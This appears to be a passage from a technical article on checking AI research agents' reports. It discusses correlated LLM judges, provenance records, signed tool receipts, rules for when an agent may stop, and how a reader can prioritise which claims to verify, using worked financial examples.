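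Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

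Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors are debatable. Panels may also do a little better on other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family contributed much more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

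Other kinds of software can have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that both erred in the same places and agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared training data could explain this, as could human graders following unwritten conventions, but the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

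A checker can run its own search, read carefully and still confirm an error if it finds the same pages the writer used, even when the two models have nothing else in common. Suppose the article with the wrong $430 million is the most prominent page on Aldermoor's revenue. The writer reads it and repeats the figure. The checker then searches for "Aldermoor revenue $430 million", and the same article is likely to come up first because it contains those words. If other sites have copied the article, the checker may find three pages that agree.

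A second check adds more when it works differently from the first. In *Beyond fabrication*, a rule-based program compared numbers with the agents' records, and a language model separately judged whether each number came from those records. When both accepted a claim, people could trace it in 51 of 52 cases. The checks were not fully independent, because the model saw only the records that the program had retrieved. Together they accepted only about half of the traceable claims. A number can also match the agent's records and still be wrong because the agent's experiment was wrong.

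## Designs that make a combined answer checkable

A checker that works on finished text has to work out which tool outputs each sentence came from. A system that records this as it searches and writes makes checking easier, and it can stop some errors before they reach the text.

### Choosing passages before writing

Many systems let the model write from everything in its context and add citations as it goes or at the end. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had the model choose its evidence first. It copied short passages from the source documents, grouped those that belonged in one sentence, and wrote each sentence from its own group, which then served as that sentence's citations. Software discarded any passage it could not find word for word in the documents, so the model could not cite an invented quotation.

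The researchers compared this with a method that cites whole documents, using an early Gemini model for both. People judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

| Task | Full support, whole documents | Full support, chosen passages | Checking time, whole documents | Checking time, chosen passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising several documents | 89.3% | 79.9% | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
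| Answering questions at length | 87.6% | 94.4% | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |

Checking was much faster in both tasks, but the summaries were less well supported. A short passage is a stricter test than a whole document, and some sentences included details from just outside the chosen passage. The passages partly supported about 42% of the 109 sentences that failed. The method also takes longer to run and uses more computing because it calls the model several times.

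Selection can introduce errors by dropping a qualifier, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works. If the system selects the main finding of the dulaglutide trial but leaves out "over 26 weeks", the sentence will match its citation but still claim too much.

The alternative is to revise a finished text by searching for evidence on each claim and editing the claims that lack it. This works on old drafts and on text from any model, but the editor can replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it. Huang describes a comparison of two older editing programs that received the same evidence. On answers to factual questions, one raised the support score by 12.9 percentage points but fully preserved the original meaning in only 16% of texts. The other raised it by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in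 90%, a difference the support score alone would not show.

The timing of citations involves a similar trade-off. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that models that cite while writing are more precise but leave more of the text uncited than models that add citations afterwards. Search quality mattered most for both approaches. Anthropic documents that its research system adds citations afterwards.

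### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a stored link from a claim to the exact tool outputs it came from. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), ordinary logs of an agent's work and PROV, a web standard for recording how a system produced something, show what the system ran but don't clearly link each claim to its evidence.

In the Tarnbeck example, the system divided dollars by euros and reported growth of 20% instead of 11.1%. The records for its two revenue figures could look like this:

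| Field | 2025 figure | 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Filing search | Financial database |
| Call | Tarnbeck, annual report for 2025 | Tarnbeck, revenue, 2024 |
| Time of call | December 1, 2026, 10:02 | December 1, 2026, 10:03 |
| Exact value | 540 million | 450 million |
| Entity | Tarnbeck, whole group | Tarnbeck, whole group |
| Measure | Revenue after refunds | Revenue after refunds |
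| Period | January to December 2025 | January to December 2024 |
| Unit | US dollars | Euros |

The call shows whether the model requested the right thing, and the time shows which version of the data it received. A checker can compare the exact value with the text to find copying errors. The last four fields record what the number means, which is information the calculator did not have.

The software can require the entity, measure, unit and period length to match before it calculates growth. Here only the units differ, so the software doesn't run the division, and the model never receives the 20% figure to put in its answer.

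With a third record containing the average exchange rate for 2024, the system can convert the euros to dollars and calculate the correct 11.1%. The record for that result lists the formula and all three inputs, so a reader can trace it back to the filing, the database and the exchange rate.

The rule depends on accurate labels. If the database returned a bare "450" and the model wrongly assumed dollars, every field would match and the check would miss the error. Wrong labels can also lead the check to reject correct work. In an example from *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a model had to subtract $60 from $500 but labelled the 60 as a plain count. The check marked the step as invalid, although the result of 440 was right.

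Even perfect labels don't show that a source is accurate. If Tarnbeck's filing overstated its revenue, the records would still be complete and the calculation would still pass. The rule also can't check a stated or implied claim that a new factory caused the growth, because there is nothing to compare.

Records are also harder to keep over a long task. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls reliably tracing each claim to its source in long runs an open problem, because agents paraphrase, summarise and pass on evidence before it reaches the text.

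### How many errors such rules catch

Mixed units seem to cause only a small share of errors. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. Nobody checked the model's labels, so the shares are approximate.

| Cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
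| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that don't match in entity, unit, measure or basis | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Wrong arithmetic or sign | 2 | 1.1% |

*FinVerify* applies rules for all five causes to finished answers. A language model fills in the labels, and fixed rules then accept the answer, reject it or decline to decide. The researchers tested it on 357 answers, 190 of them wrong, and compared it with a language model acting as judge. It accepted 21 of the wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, compared with 155 for the judge. It rejected 65 of the correct answers and declined to decide on the rest. A company that used it to block answers would lose most of the correct ones or have to send them to a person.

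*FinVerify* did much better on 600 answers about company accounts in which official tags already give each number's meaning, period and unit. It accepted one of 96 wrong answers and rejected 17 correct ones, which suggests that provenance rules work best when the source supplies the tags. The judge's results aren't a fair comparison because it did not have access to all the same filings.

The newest models still mistake what numbers refer to. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. That number is in the filings, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A check that only looked for the number in the source would accept the wrong answer.

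| Model | Digits and arithmetic match the source | Number refers to the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% |

Totals for groups of firms were the hardest to get right. The number referred to the right thing in 42% to 49% of claims about these totals, compared with 88% to 100% of claims about a single firm's holding on the same type of form. The results for totals come from only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

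Checking software can have bugs too. Claude's score in the last column rose from 70.8% to 93.8% while Zhu and colleagues were correcting their checker, although Claude's answers had not changed.

### Records that the model cannot alter

The simplest way to get provenance records is to have the model write them, but the model can get them wrong. In *OmniTrace* (2026), a Qwen model was prompted to give a citation after each sentence. Only 31% of its answers about videos cited a valid source, and its accuracy on videos fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. Of 120 answers about audio that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions.

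In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained another Qwen model to attach a record to each sentence of its answer, naming the tool call, the evidence and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference. The model got no reward for an answer if any record failed a check. It answered 78.2% of questions about images correctly and made 3,486 tool calls, compared with 70.9% and 4,949 calls for the same model trained only to use tools. But the *TRACER* model also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Before that stage it scored 73.6%, so the records alone may have added less than three points.

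It is safer to have the software that runs the tools create the records. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) calls these records receipts. Each contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.

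Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses, two-thirds of them with an inserted error. It caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. It added about 12 milliseconds per response. The six types of error were equally common and their published detection rates average 87%, so the overall figure of 91% may be slightly too high. Real errors may also be subtler than the inserted ones. Receipts don't detect false tool data, bad reasoning or a misleading paraphrase of a correct result.

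A tool call that fails silently can still have a valid receipt, so the model must still state whether the tool returned a usable result. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) partly addresses this problem by distinguishing calls that software rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed.

Users of commercial products usually can't inspect such receipts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs a model's reasoning so that its own servers can recognise it later, but that outsiders can't use this kind of signature to verify the record. According to the paper, Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs but doesn't sign each call.

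Software can also use these records to decide whether an agent may finish. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, let an agent finish only if every required claim had a record of a successful call, the record covered the right entity and dates, and repeating the calculation gave the same value. In 66 runs that began with evidence missing, the agent never stopped early with an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under an existing control program. The stricter rule added about one turn and a quarter of a cent per run. However, the tasks were artificial, and somebody had to list the required claims in advance, which is practical for a standard financial summary but much harder for an open research question.

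### Saved pages and calculations that can be rerun

If an agent saves a copy of each page it reads, readers can check its answer against the same text even after the website changes or deletes the page. For *NumTrace*, Zhu and colleagues froze 2,163 documents and recorded a hash of the whole collection, so anyone repeating the test can confirm that nothing has changed. They also recorded where in each document the reference figures appear. Recording locations in this way lets an answer open each citation at the exact line. The developer has to store the copies, though, and may not have the right to show readers material from a subscription service.

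An answer should also keep the formula and inputs for each calculation, so a reader can rerun it or replace a wrong exchange rate. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often put fixed values in financial models where formulas belonged. The results looked complete, but nobody could update them.

Rerunning a calculation does little to show that it was the right one. Only two of the 190 errors that Guan and colleagues sorted were mistakes in arithmetic or sign. In another case, an agent calculating one division's share of revenue at Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker, divided by total revenue and got 19.1%. The correct denominator gave 17.5%, but rerunning the agent's calculation would give 19.1% again.

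### Answers that state conflicts and gaps

Even a system that keeps excellent records can fail to show the reader that its sources disagree. Aldermoor's earlier revenue was either $400 million or $430 million, depending on the source, so a checkable answer would give both figures and explain that growth was 15% if the first is right and 7% if the second is. The reader would then know that the conflict matters and which figure to investigate.

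The agent in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) has instructions to record a conflict before fixing it, and to state in the report when evidence is insufficient and how that affects the conclusions. The agent in *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) stores exact quotations with their web addresses and keeps contradictory findings alongside earlier ones. Its reports scored 1.8 points higher overall than those of the best competing system using the same model. That test measured report quality, so it doesn't show that readers could check the reports more easily.

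The research assistant Asta adds the label "LLM memory" to claims it wrote without retrieved evidence. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found such claims in one collection of Asta's reports but hardly any in a second. For half of the queries, the reports cited more publications than Asta's search had classed as relevant, so a list of the relevant results would not include every reference.

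Better source labels may not make answers much more accurate. In an experiment Huang describes, keeping the labels visible to the model raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. There is also little evidence on whether the labels help people. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how experts use provenance information in practice.

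### Which 20 claims to check

Even with good records, few readers can check all 200 claims in a long report. Those with time for 20 should favour claims that would do the most damage if wrong and claims that combine the most sources. Combining sources creates more chances to mix units, periods or entities, and the group totals in *NumTrace* suggest that this is a weakness even in strong models.

Suppose a buyer is using a 200-claim report to decide whether to acquire Tarnbeck. The buyer gives a claim 10 points if an error could change the decision, 3 if it could change an important part of the analysis, and 1 if it is background. The buyer also assumes that a claim has a 4% chance of being wrong if it rests on one source, 10% if it combines two, and 25% if it combines three or more. These numbers are illustrative. The priority of a claim is:

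priority = points × chance of error

Each cell below gives the number of claims, followed by the priority of each one.

| Consequence of an error | One source | Two sources | Three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could change the decision | 12 claims, 0.40 | 8 claims, 1.00 | 5 claims, 2.50 |
| Could change part of the analysis | 40 claims, 0.12 | 15 claims, 0.30 | 5 claims, 0.75 |
| Background | 95 claims, 0.04 | 15 claims, 0.10 | 5 claims, 0.25 |

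The buyer starts with the five claims at 2.50. The 11.1% growth rate is one of them because it depends on the filing, the database and an exchange rate. The eight claims at 1.00 and the five at 0.75 come next, which makes 18. The buyer gives the last two places to single-source claims that could change the decision, such as the size of Tarnbeck's debt.

If the buyer recognises every error, they would find an average of 3.4 errors by checking these 20 claims, compared with 1.3 by checking 20 chosen at random. The difference is larger when errors are weighted by their consequences. The chosen claims account for about 56% of the report's total priority, compared with an average of 10% for a random 20.

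Provenance records make this ranking easier, because software can use them to count the inputs behind each claim. It should count copies of one press release as a single source. It can also count how many later claims depend on a figure. If the €450 million feeds into the growth rate, a forecast and the proposed price, it should score higher than a single background fact, even though it comes from one source.

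The ranking can miss a serious error in a claim that looked safe. The buyer could use the last two checks on randomly chosen claims instead, which would give up less than 2% of the total priority. Two checks are too few to measure an error rate, but a buyer who does this for every report will gradually learn whether single-source claims are wrong only 4% of the time.
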